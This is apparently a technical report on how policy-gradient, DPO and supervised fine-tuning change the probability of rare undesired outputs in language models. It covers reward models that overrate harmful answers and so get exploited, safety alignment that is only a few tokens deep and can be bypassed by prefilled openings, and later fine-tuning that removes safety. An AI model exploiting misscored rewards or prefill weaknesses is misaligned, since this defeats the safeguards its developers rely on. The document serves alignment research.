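$$0.5\times0.731\times0.843\times0.907\times\dots\approx0.24.$$

When the update uses the raw reward, the policy never samples the good output in about a quarter of runs. In this example, subtracting the exact average reward would prevent that, because sampling the undesired output would then lower its logit.

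The plain softmax gradient keeps the policy from getting permanently stuck on one output, even with raw rewards. The update to the drawn output is multiplied by $1-\pi(y)$, which shrinks as that output's probability approaches 1. In the same example, the chance of drawing only the undesired output for $n$ steps falls roughly as $1/n$, so the policy eventually draws the good one.

Mei and colleagues measure this tendency with the committal rate, which is how quickly an output's probability would approach 1 if the policy drew nothing else. They use it to prove a trade-off for algorithms that use only the rewards of their own samples. If such an algorithm reaches the best output with probability 1, the shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/t$. If it converges faster, it has a positive chance of never reaching the best output. The slow decline of the plain gradient is therefore necessary for reaching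 the best output reliably. Using a larger fixed batch size doesn't remove the trade-off.

The proofs assume that rewards contain no noise. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes training several policies. If each of five runs had an independent 24% chance of committing to the wrong output, the chance that all five did so would be 0.08%. The developer would still have to identify a good run, which is easy here but hard when runs differ only in the rate of a rare failure.

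#### Convergence at any constant learning rate

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain sampled gradient reaches the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. The theorem covers a single choice among finitely many options and allows noisy rewards, but it requires every option to have a different average reward. If more than one answer is acceptable and each acceptable answer gets a reward of 1, this condition fails, and the paper leaves that case open.

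The proof first shows that the policy samples at least two outputs infinitely often. If the only possible outputs are a good one and an undesired one, the policy therefore never stops producing the undesired one, even though its probability approaches zero.

The theorem also gives no useful limit on how long convergence takes. The researchers ran simulations with four options whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, $-0.1$ and $-0.4$, starting from equal probabilities. They tried learning rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten runs of a million steps each. An earlier theorem guaranteed convergence in a comparable problem only for learning rates below about 0.00007.

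| Learning rate | Runs still far from the best option after a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 |

Most runs at the two highest rates reached an even smaller error than those at the lower rates, and reached it faster. The other runs at those two rates got stuck with nearly all the probability on a worse option. If that option were a harmful answer, the model would give it almost every time. The paper suggests that raising the learning rate during training might work better than keeping it constant, because small rates did better early and large rates did better near the end.

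The update rule may partly explain the longer plateaus, whose cause the paper calls unclear. Suppose the learning rate is 1,000 and the first draw is the second-best option, which returns its average reward of 0.05. That option's logit rises by 37.5 and the others each fall by 12.5, leaving the other three options with a combined probability of about $6\times10^{-22}$. Convergence remains certain in theory, but drawing a different option could take longer than any real training run.

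### What fails to carry over to real training

None of these theorems covers the full combination of a deep network, the Adam optimiser and the clipped, standardised updates of GRPO.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and very large groups, standardising divides by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ on each prompt, so training raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{1-p(x)}$ instead of the average of $1-p(x)$. If $p$ falls from 1% to 0.1% on one prompt and rises from 50% to 55% on another, the standardised objective improves, although the average failure rate $\bar p$ rises from 25.5% to 27.6%. So even a perfect reward and tiny exact steps no longer guarantee that $\bar p$ never rises.

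Adam weakens the protection that comes from an output being rare. It divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so a parameter with a tiny but steady gradient still moves by about the full learning rate. In the tabular model with exact gradients, a rewarded failure would go from one in a million to one half in about 7 units of training time instead of 500,000, which is nearly as fast as the loose bound $p_0e^{2t}$ allows. Shang and colleagues' result on scoring errors also no longer follows, because it relies on rare outputs having little weight in the update. In a network, common outputs also contribute to the gradient of each shared parameter, so the speed-up is probably much smaller.

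PPO's clipping limits how much each token's probability can rise, often to 20% per batch, but the probability of a whole answer can rise much more. For example, if a 100-token answer has a probability of one in a million and its tokens are all about equally likely, each token has a probability of about 0.87. Each could rise to nearly 1 without reaching the limit, which would make the whole answer almost certain. Clipping also doesn't stop updates to other tokens from changing the probability of a token that the policy never sampled.

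The argument that exact gradient flow never raises $\bar p$ under a 0-or-1 reward also holds for deep networks, but there is no practical way to compute the smoothness constant needed to derive a safe learning rate from it. The exponential bounds are less useful still, because their exponents grow with $F^2$ in the linear model, so feature vectors of length 10 make them a hundred times larger than vectors of length 1 do, and in a network the features also change during training. The language-model experiments of Shang and colleagues measured average reward and don't test these bounds on rare outputs.

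## What changes when outputs share the parameters of a neural network?

In the tabular model, training on one output affects the others only through the softmax. A network computes the logits of all outputs, on all prompts, from the same parameters, so each update also changes the logits of outputs that were never sampled in training. For a rare failure, this indirect effect can be much larger than the effect of training on the failure itself.

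### One training step as a product of three factors

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for the indirect effect. Take a model that writes a single token. Training makes one step with learning rate $\eta$ on a prompt $x_u$, and someone then observes the model on another prompt $x_o$. To first order in $\eta$, the log-probabilities on $x_o$ change by

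$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot|x_o)=-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u).$$

The left side is a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. On the right, starting from the end:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the training residual, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit on the training prompt. For supervised training on a target token $y$, it equals $\pi-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 at $y$ and 0 elsewhere. It shrinks as the model learns the target.
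- $\mathcal{K}$ is the kernel, a matrix that measures similarity from the model's point of view. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the parameters, one for a token's logit on $x_o$ and one for a token's logit on $x_u$. If the entry is large, a parameter change that moves one logit also moves the other.
- $\mathcal{A}=I-\mathbf{1}\pi^{\top}$ is the softmax term. It subtracts the probability-weighted average change from every logit's change, as the shared term does in the tabular equations. (It is unrelated to the advantage $A(y)$.)

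The formula follows from the chain rule. The residual and the gradients on $x_u$ determine the parameter update, the gradients on $x_o$ determine how that update changes the logits on $x_o$, and the softmax converts those changes into changes in log-probability.

For a policy gradient averaged over the policy's own samples, the residual for output $y$ is $-\pi(y)A(y)$. The formula then reduces to the tabular equation if the kernel is the identity matrix, and to the equation for a linear softmax policy if the kernel consists of inner products of fixed feature vectors.

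Suppose two common answers share almost all the probability equally and have advantages of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. A failure with a probability of one in a million has an advantage of $-1$, so its own contribution lowers its logit at a rate of $10^{-6}$. If the kernel entry between the failure and the better common answer is 0.1, where an answer's entry with itself is 1, the better answer raises the failure's logit at a rate of $0.1\times0.5\times0.1=0.005$, which is 5,000 times as fast. If the failure resembles the worse common answer instead, its logit falls at that rate, even if the policy never samples the failure. In a network, whether a rare failure's logit rises or falls can therefore depend mainly on which common outputs the failure resembles.

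For longer answers, the formula applies to each token and sums over the tokens of the training answer. The kernel also depends on the preceding text. Ren and Sutherland treat the kernel as slowly changing, but concede that the assumption of a constant kernel might be too strong for language models.

Ren and Sutherland tracked these effects in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. During supervised training, paraphrases of the target answer first became slightly more likely and later less likely. Versions with its words shuffled became less likely throughout. An answer to one training question also kept becoming more likely as a response to unrelated questions. They suggest that this causes some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned for another.

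### The squeezing effect

Pushing an output's probability down can have worse side effects than pushing one up. On a single softmax, a push of strength $s$ against output $y^-$ lowers its logit by $s(1-\pi(y^-))$ and raises the logit of every other output $z$ by $s\,\pi(z)$, so the most likely of those outputs gets the largest increase.

For example, suppose a model usually invents a source when a user asks for one to support a claim. The table shows the effect of one push with $s=1$, first against a rare insult and then against the invented source.

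| Answer | Before | After a push against the insult | After a push against the invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 70% | 79.9% | 59.4% |
| Admission that it knows none | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| Change of subject | 9.9% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| Insult | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.11% |

Training against the insult lowers its probability by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the probability of the invented source rises by almost 10 points, nearly all of it taken from the two harmless answers. If the insult and the invented source both count as undesired, $p$ rises from 70.1% to about 80%. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

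For small steps, an output $z$ other than the penalised one gains probability exactly when

$$\pi(z)>\sum_w\pi(w)^2-\pi(y^-).$$

When training penalises the insult, the threshold is 0.54, so only the invented source becomes more likely. The threshold is negative when training penalises the invented source, so every other answer becomes more likely. Squeezing is therefore strongest when the policy is concentrated on one output and the penalised output is already unlikely.

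For a softmax layer on fixed features, Ren and Sutherland prove that the penalised output always loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. They present their other claims as trends, which they illustrate with a toy 50-class classifier. When the classes had nearly equal probabilities, penalising one spread its lost probability evenly across the others. When a few classes held most of the probability and the penalised class had a probability of about one in 100,000, only the most likely class gained.

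Sampling from the policy limits the effect. If a policy insults the user once in a thousand answers, only one sample in a thousand produces this push, whereas a fixed dataset can include the insult in every pass.

### DPO trains on rewards without sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from a fixed dataset of prompts, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for a KL penalty, an output's reward equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ plus a constant, which cancels in the gap between two rewards. DPO then puts the model under training in place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the probability of the recorded choices, which means minimising

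$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\Big),\qquad\sigma(a)=\frac1{1+e^{-a}}.$$

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) recounts Rafailov and colleagues' result that, under mild assumptions, DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with a KL penalty. The two methods can still move towards that policy in very different ways.

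The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the preferred answer falls from 1% to 0.1% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.001%, the ratio rises from 1 to 100 and the loss improves, even though about 1.9 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability during successful DPO training. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

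This effect can't occur in a tabular policy with one prompt. DPO raises the logit of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$ by the same amount, so $\log\pi(y^+)$ changes in proportion to $1-\pi(y^+)+\pi(y^-)$, which is never negative. Squeezing also cancels, because the update toward $y^+$ subtracts from every logit exactly what the update away from $y^-$ adds. In a language model, squeezing can occur once the two answers diverge, because the model then predicts their next tokens from different preceding text.

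*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the one-step change for a general model. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of $\log\pi(y^+)$ and $\log\pi(y^-)$ with respect to the parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+-g^-$. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives from this that the rejected answer loses probability only if $g^+\cdot g^-<\|g^-\|^2$. The same calculation for the preferred answer gives

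$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\propto\|g^+\|^2-g^+\cdot g^-.$$

The preferred answer therefore loses probability if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is sufficiently longer.

### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues showed displacement in a simple setting. They took statements that a model must agree or disagree with in one token, fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

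This can happen because of how the last layer of a language model computes logits. Each token's logit is the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. DPO pushes the hidden vector along the difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. Any component the two unembeddings share cancels in that difference.

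Suppose the unembeddings are $(1,0)$ for "No", $(1,-1)$ for "Never" and $(-1,1)$ for "Yes", where the first coordinate represents negation. Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives $(0,1)$, which has no negation component. Moving the hidden vector 3 units in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 3 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. A model that started with 90% "No", 2% "Never" and 8% "Yes" now answers "Yes" 64% of the time and "No" 36% of the time. The DPO loss for preferring "No" to "Never" still decreases, because "No" is now about 900 times as likely as "Never", up from 45 times.

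This toy example keeps the unembeddings fixed, but the theorems of Razin and colleagues let them change too. They also assume that each text has its own freely trainable hidden vector. This is closer to a real network than the tabular model is, but it still leaves out most of the parameter sharing between texts.

For longer answers, the theory suggests a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

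$$\mathrm{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^--\|H^+\|^2.$$

The CHES score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but computing it takes only one run of the model over each answer. To test it, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 answer pairs, with scores that differed between groups. In the UltraFeedback dataset, ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the preferred answers fell. Training on groups with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. The number of edits that separate the two answers, which earlier work had proposed as a measure of similarity, didn't predict displacement.

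### Safety training that made refusals rarer

Razin and colleagues' most serious example is an attempt to make chat models refuse more often. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and drew two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and they treated refusals as preferred. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. They ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

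On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. If every non-refusal counts as undesired, the Llama model's average failure rate $\bar p$ rose from 25.6% to 66.6%, although the training was meant only to make the model refuse.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair raises the probability of one refusal and lowers that of a very similar one, much like training on "No" and "Never". Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not explain them. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

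To fix this, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the problem returned when they kept more. The filter mostly selects pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so dropping pairs whose answers are both refusals or both non-refusals might achieve much of the benefit without the score.

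Razin and colleagues' result is hard to explain by squeezing alone. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to be worst when the rejected answers come from elsewhere and are improbable under the model, and they expect sampling answers from the model to reduce it. In the refusal experiment, both the preferred and rejected answers came from the model.

The evidence for squeezing is better in DPO on ready-made datasets. Ren and Sutherland found that preferred answers, rejected answers and paraphrases of both eventually lost probability. To see where the probability went, they summed the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in each preferred answer. This sum rose from $-113$ to $-63$ over eight passes through the data, which means the model's predictions became much more concentrated, although the most likely tokens need not form an answer the model would write.

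Their remedy is to include the rejected answers in the supervised training before DPO, so that DPO doesn't lower the probability of text that is already improbable. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers better than the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. This remedy is risky when the rejected answers are harmful, because it first makes them more likely.

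*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also read images, traces squeezing to rejected answers that the model already easily distinguishes from the preferred ones. DPO makes smaller updates on such pairs, but often not small enough. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and uses a regulariser that keeps the preferred answers about as likely as before. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind the DPO loss with other measures chosen to resist displacement.

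Similarity between answers can also help. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one DPO step on a single pair also raised the probability of close variants of the preferred answer, while that of unrelated answers hardly changed. When few answers are acceptable, it matters more where the lost probability goes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about maths and reasoning, where earlier studies found that DPO tends to reduce performance.

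Shared parameters also make different behaviours compete. Im and Li trained the last layer of Llama-2-7B with DPO to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements that express various traits and beliefs. The model learned a behaviour faster if its "Yes" statements and "No" statements had more distinct hidden vectors. In their analysis, each behaviour has a difference vector, which is the mean hidden vector of its "Yes" statements minus that of its "No" statements. The first update follows the average of these difference vectors. If two behaviours have perpendicular difference vectors of lengths 10 and 1, this update improves the logits 100 times as much for the behaviour with the longer vector. Training may therefore be slow to correct a kind of failure that looks much like acceptable behaviour, while easier distinctions dominate the updates.

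### Why the first tokens matter most

So far, this report has mostly treated an undesired output as a single item with its own probability. But a language model generates an output token by token, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how much each position contributes to a change in $p$.

Let $s$ be the text of the answer so far, $\pi(s)$ the probability that the model writes it, and $q(s)$ the probability that an answer that begins with $s$ ends up in the undesired set $B$. Let $u_s(i)$ be the probability that the next token is $i$ given that the answer ends up in $B$, and $v_s(i)$ the same given that it doesn't. If training changes the next-token logits after $s$ by small amounts $\Delta z_s(i)$, then

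$$\Delta p\approx\sum_s\pi(s)\;q(s)\big(1-q(s)\big)\sum_i\big(u_s(i)-v_s(i)\big)\Delta z_s(i).$$

Huang and colleagues state this for the aligned probability $1-p$, which only reverses the sign. The formula holds for any small change in the logits, whatever training method causes it.

The inner sum measures how far the update favours tokens typical of undesired answers. Its effect is small if the model rarely reaches $s$, or if $s$ already largely determines whether the answer will be undesired, so that $q(s)$ is close to 0 or 1.

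Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with "Sorry" as its first token 99.9% of the time and with "Sure" 0.1% of the time. It then gives a harmful answer 95% of the time after "Sure" and 0.001% of the time after "Sorry". The total probability of a harmful answer is $p\approx0.096\%$. The weight $\pi(s)q(s)(1-q(s))$ is about 0.00096 at the start of the answer but only $0.001\times0.95\times0.05\approx0.00005$ after "Sure". A given change in the logits can therefore change $p$ about 20 times as much at the first token as it can after "Sure".

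Huang and colleagues attribute the importance of early tokens to the prefix probability $\pi(s)$, which shrinks with every additional token. That can't be the whole reason, because there are also more possible prefixes at later positions, and the probabilities of all prefixes at a position sum to one. Another reason is that the average of $q(s)(1-q(s))$ can't rise from one position to the next, since each new token can only add information about how the answer will end. In the example, this average falls about seventeenfold after the first token.

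The first token also strongly influences whether a model refuses a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) studies why these refusals happen by applying Ren and Sutherland's one-step formula to the first token.

### Safe on the prompt, unsafe after an unusual opening

The model in this example fails in fewer than one in a thousand answers to the request, but in 95% of answers that begin with "Sure". Some interfaces let users write the first words of an answer, which the model then continues. Lowering the probability of "Sure" to 0.01% would cut $p$ about ninefold without changing the 95% failure rate after "Sure".

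Reward training gives little direct pressure to fix what follows such an opening, because in the example only 1.6% of groups of 16 samples contain an answer that begins with "Sure". The 95% could still change because outputs share the network's parameters, but any such change depends on the kernel.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls a model's safety alignment shallow if training has changed the base model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a response. Such a model can look safe in ordinary tests but fail if something makes it start a response without a refusal. The paper also found that making an unaligned model more likely to open with a refusal was enough to make it about as safe as an aligned one.

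*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation. A base model tends to continue whatever kind of answer it has started, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Once an answer begins with a refusal, the base model can already complete it, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The paper makes the idealised assumption that the model gives each later token in the training answers a probability above $1-\epsilon$. It proves that, at the start of training, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at these positions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds the gradient of the logits. It derives the same concentration on early tokens for supervised training and DPO.

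Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off well below 1. They argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text. With $\epsilon=0.5$, however, the bound equals $C$, so it no longer implies that the gradient is small. Supervised training still pushes up a token with probability 0.5 about half as strongly as a very unlikely one. The measurements therefore support a weaker training signal at later tokens, but not one close to zero.

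Training doesn't have to produce shallow changes. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as still shallow in this sense, but it trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding how to respond. The difference between the trained and untrained models then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

### How later supervised training can bring failures back

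Developers and users often fine-tune a model again after safety training. Supervised training raises the logit of the target answer and lowers every other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability. If the most likely of these other answers are safe refusals, their logits fall the most.

Huang and colleagues separate this resistance from the pull of the new data. With a single choice of output, the identity matrix as the kernel, and $d(i)$ as the share of output $i$ in the training data, their result becomes

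$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=(1-p)\sum_iv(i)^2-p\sum_iu(i)^2+\sum_i\big(u(i)-v(i)\big)d(i).$$

They call the first two terms the rebound force and the last the driving force. The sum of squares measures how narrow a group of answers is. It is 1 if the group has a single wording and $1/m$ if it has $m$ equally likely wordings.

Suppose a model has one good answer and one undesired answer, whose probability $p$ is one in a million, and someone trains it with supervised fine-tuning on the undesired answer. The rebound and driving forces are then almost equal, and $p$ reaches one half after about 7.4 units of training time. With 100 equally likely good answers, the rebound force is close to zero, and the same rise takes about 14.7 units. Supervised training can undo about 500,000 units of plain policy-gradient training in under 15 units because its push on a target doesn't shrink when the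 target is rare.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained the models on safe answers to harmful prompts, then on unsafe answers. The rate of safe answers quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained to misbehave also recovered after a few steps on harmless data. But unsafe training data would lower safety even without a rebound force, so this experiment can't show whether such a force contributed.

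A more specific test varied the diversity of the safe answers, from a fixed template to many styles. Starting from the same rate of safe answers, models trained on less diverse answers lost their safety faster. This also happened when the second stage used only Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, which should exert little driving force on safety. However, the full formula multiplies the model's answers on harmful prompts by the kernel and then by its answers on the training prompts. For ordinary instructions, which the model rarely refuses, the size of the rebound therefore depends heavily on the kernel, which the experiments didn't measure.

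Some effects of the earlier training also remained after the reversal. When Huang and colleagues retrained models on the first dataset, those that had originally trained on it for longer relearned it faster, even though all the models behaved about the same on the measurements taken before retraining. The same was true of misaligned behaviour, so a model that seems repaired may become misaligned again after only a few training steps on bad data.

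Huang and colleagues claim only that their experiments are consistent with the theory, since nobody can measure the two forces directly in a model of this size. The theory assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable, and its result on rebound covers supervised training with limited data, not later reinforcement learning on other tasks. The researchers also measured the percentage of safe answers, so their results don't show how quickly a one-in-a-million failure would return.

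## What happens when the reward model scores undesired outputs highly?

If the reward model overrates even a small fraction of undesired outputs, training can reduce failures at first and later make them common. The later rise is hard to predict from the total failure rate, because the overrated outputs are initially too rare to affect it much. A KL penalty may not prevent the rise. In experiments, language models have learned rewarded misbehaviour within a few hundred training steps.

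### A failure rate that falls, then rises

Suppose the reference policy fails 1% of the time and every acceptable output scores 0. Of the undesired outputs, 99% score $-2$ and the remaining 1% are misscored at $+5$, so the misscored outputs start with a probability of one in ten thousand. Weighting each group by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the tilted optimum, gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{99}\Big(0.99\,e^{-2/\beta}+0.01\,e^{5/\beta}\Big).$$

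| $1/\beta$ | Failures scored $-2$ | Failures scored $+5$ | Total $p$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.01% | 1% | −0.019 |
| 0.25 | 0.60% | 0.035% | 0.64% | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.37% | 0.12% | 0.49% | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.071 |
| 1.5 | 0.04% | 15.4% | 15.5% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.006% | 69% | 69% | 3.4 |

As the penalty weakens, $p$ falls for as long as undesired outputs score lower on average than the others. The undesired outputs' average score starts at $-1.93$, but it rises because the tilt also shifts probability within the undesired set towards the misscored outputs. When these hold two sevenths of the set's probability, the average reaches 0, the same as for the other outputs, and $p$ stops falling. This happens at $1/\beta\approx0.53$, where $p$ is about 0.49%.

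A developer who measured the initial decline and extrapolated it to $1/\beta=2$ would predict a failure rate of about 0.02%, but the true rate is about 3,000 times higher. The developer wouldn't notice the problem by tracking the average reward, because it rises throughout.

Checking the reward of each failure gives an earlier warning than only counting failures. At $1/\beta=0.5$, a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about 49 failures, down from 100, but about 12 of them would be misscored with high rewards, up from 1.

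With the plain policy gradient, the problem can stay hidden even longer. In the tabular model with a single wording for each of the three kinds of output, even the misscored output loses probability at first, because the good output, which is common, takes probability from both of the others. The failure rate falls for about 8,000 units of training time, to less than one in ten thousand. It then rises and passes 50% after about 14,000 units, with the increase from 1% to 50% taking only about the last 11 units.

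Making the misscored outputs rarer before fine-tuning helps little at the optimum. If their initial probability drops from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million, the value of $1/\beta$ at which they reach 50% only doubles, from 1.8 to 3.7.

### Low average error is not enough

The reward model in this example is excellent by the usual standard of average error. If the misscored outputs should have scored $-2$ like the rest, it is off by 7 points on one output in ten thousand, which averages to 0.0007 points per output.

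In a summary of their ICML 2025 paper, Lukas Fluri and colleagues examine when a reward model's low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst. They call a distribution of training data safe if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on that data has a regret below $L$. The error is measured as a fraction of the reward range.

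Any distribution that includes every possible output is safe if $\epsilon$ is small enough. For a single prompt, their guarantee requires

$$\epsilon<\frac{D_{\min}\,L}{\sqrt2},$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the rarest output's probability in the training data. They also show that this limit is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. If the rarest output has a probability of one in a billion and $L$ is 10%, the average error must stay below $7\times10^{-11}$. Many particular paragraphs of text are far rarer than that.

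For a fixed $\epsilon$, however, a low average error may not prevent a bad policy from being optimal. Suppose a bad policy writes only outputs that together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the training data. A reward model that gives those outputs the maximum score and otherwise matches the true reward has an average error below $\epsilon$, but makes the bad policy optimal. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies with no outputs in common, then no data distribution is safe, because their shares of the data can't add up to more than one. With $\epsilon=1\%$, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough. The paper's example of a rare style is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

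A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this result for RLHF in which the reference policy generates the answers that people compare. The resulting data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

At the tilted optimum, if all other outputs score 0, an output with starting probability $q$ reaches 50% once the reward model scores it at about $\beta\log(1/q)$. Such an overestimate adds about $q\beta\log(1/q)$ to the average error, which approaches zero as $q$ shrinks. With $\beta=1$ and $q$ at one in a million, the output needs a score of 13.8, and the average error grows by 0.000014 points. A rarer output needs a slightly larger error to reach 50%, but that error is much harder to find in the data.

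These worst-case results prove that a dangerous reward model with low average error exists, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce one. A neural reward model that has learned to reject bomb recipes may well also reject bomb recipes that contain cat emojis. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and call their results only weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use.

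They also assume that the policy reaches its optimum. Shang and colleagues found that errors on outputs the policy rarely produces do little harm when training is short. Both results can hold for the same reward model, so it may be harmless in a short training run but disastrous in a long one.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They find that whether a KL penalty can limit the damage from this error depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $s$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-as}$ for every $a>0$.

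When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. To construct one, choose a high threshold $s$ and raise the total probability of outputs that score above it to $c/s$. These outputs then add at least $c$ points to the average. The cost is roughly

$$\frac cs\,\log\frac{c/s}{P_0(r>s)},$$

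where $P_0(r>s)$ is their probability under the reference policy. With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than $s$, so the cost approaches zero as the threshold rises.

For example, let $P_0(r>s)=s^{-3}$, with $c=10$ and a threshold of one million. The probability of outputs that score above the threshold rises from $10^{-18}$ to one in 100,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the KL divergence would grow with the threshold, so making extreme outputs more likely would be an inefficient way to raise the average reward.

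If the extreme scores are errors, optimisation hardly changes the average true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to the lack of improvement in the average, and the failure rate can still be low. In this construction, it can be one in 100,000 if every extreme output is undesired, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a billion uses.

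The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty coefficient, both the reward and the divergence would keep growing. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Scores are always bounded when a model has a maximum output length, so the theorem matters in practice only if the largest scores are very large.

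#### What light tails do and don't guarantee

The outcome can be much better when the error has light tails. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the averages in the tilted optimum stay finite, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error, so the error doesn't affect how the true reward is distributed at the optimum. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true reward then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true reward is unbounded.

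This result depends mainly on the assumption that errors are independent of true reward, which seems not to hold in practice, as Kwa and colleagues concede. They give an example where errors average zero at every level of true reward, but only outputs of middling quality have any error. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to middling outputs with large positive errors, and as selection for high scores gets stronger, the average true reward returns to its starting level.

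A similar problem arises if the reward model's scores are noisier for undesired outputs, which is plausible when its training data contain few of them. Suppose acceptable outputs have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and undesired ones have mean $-2$ and standard deviation 2. If $p$ starts at 1%, it falls to 0.5% at $1/\beta=0.67$, returns to 1% at 1.33 and reaches 95% at 3. So $p$ can fall and then rise even without a separate group of misscored outputs.

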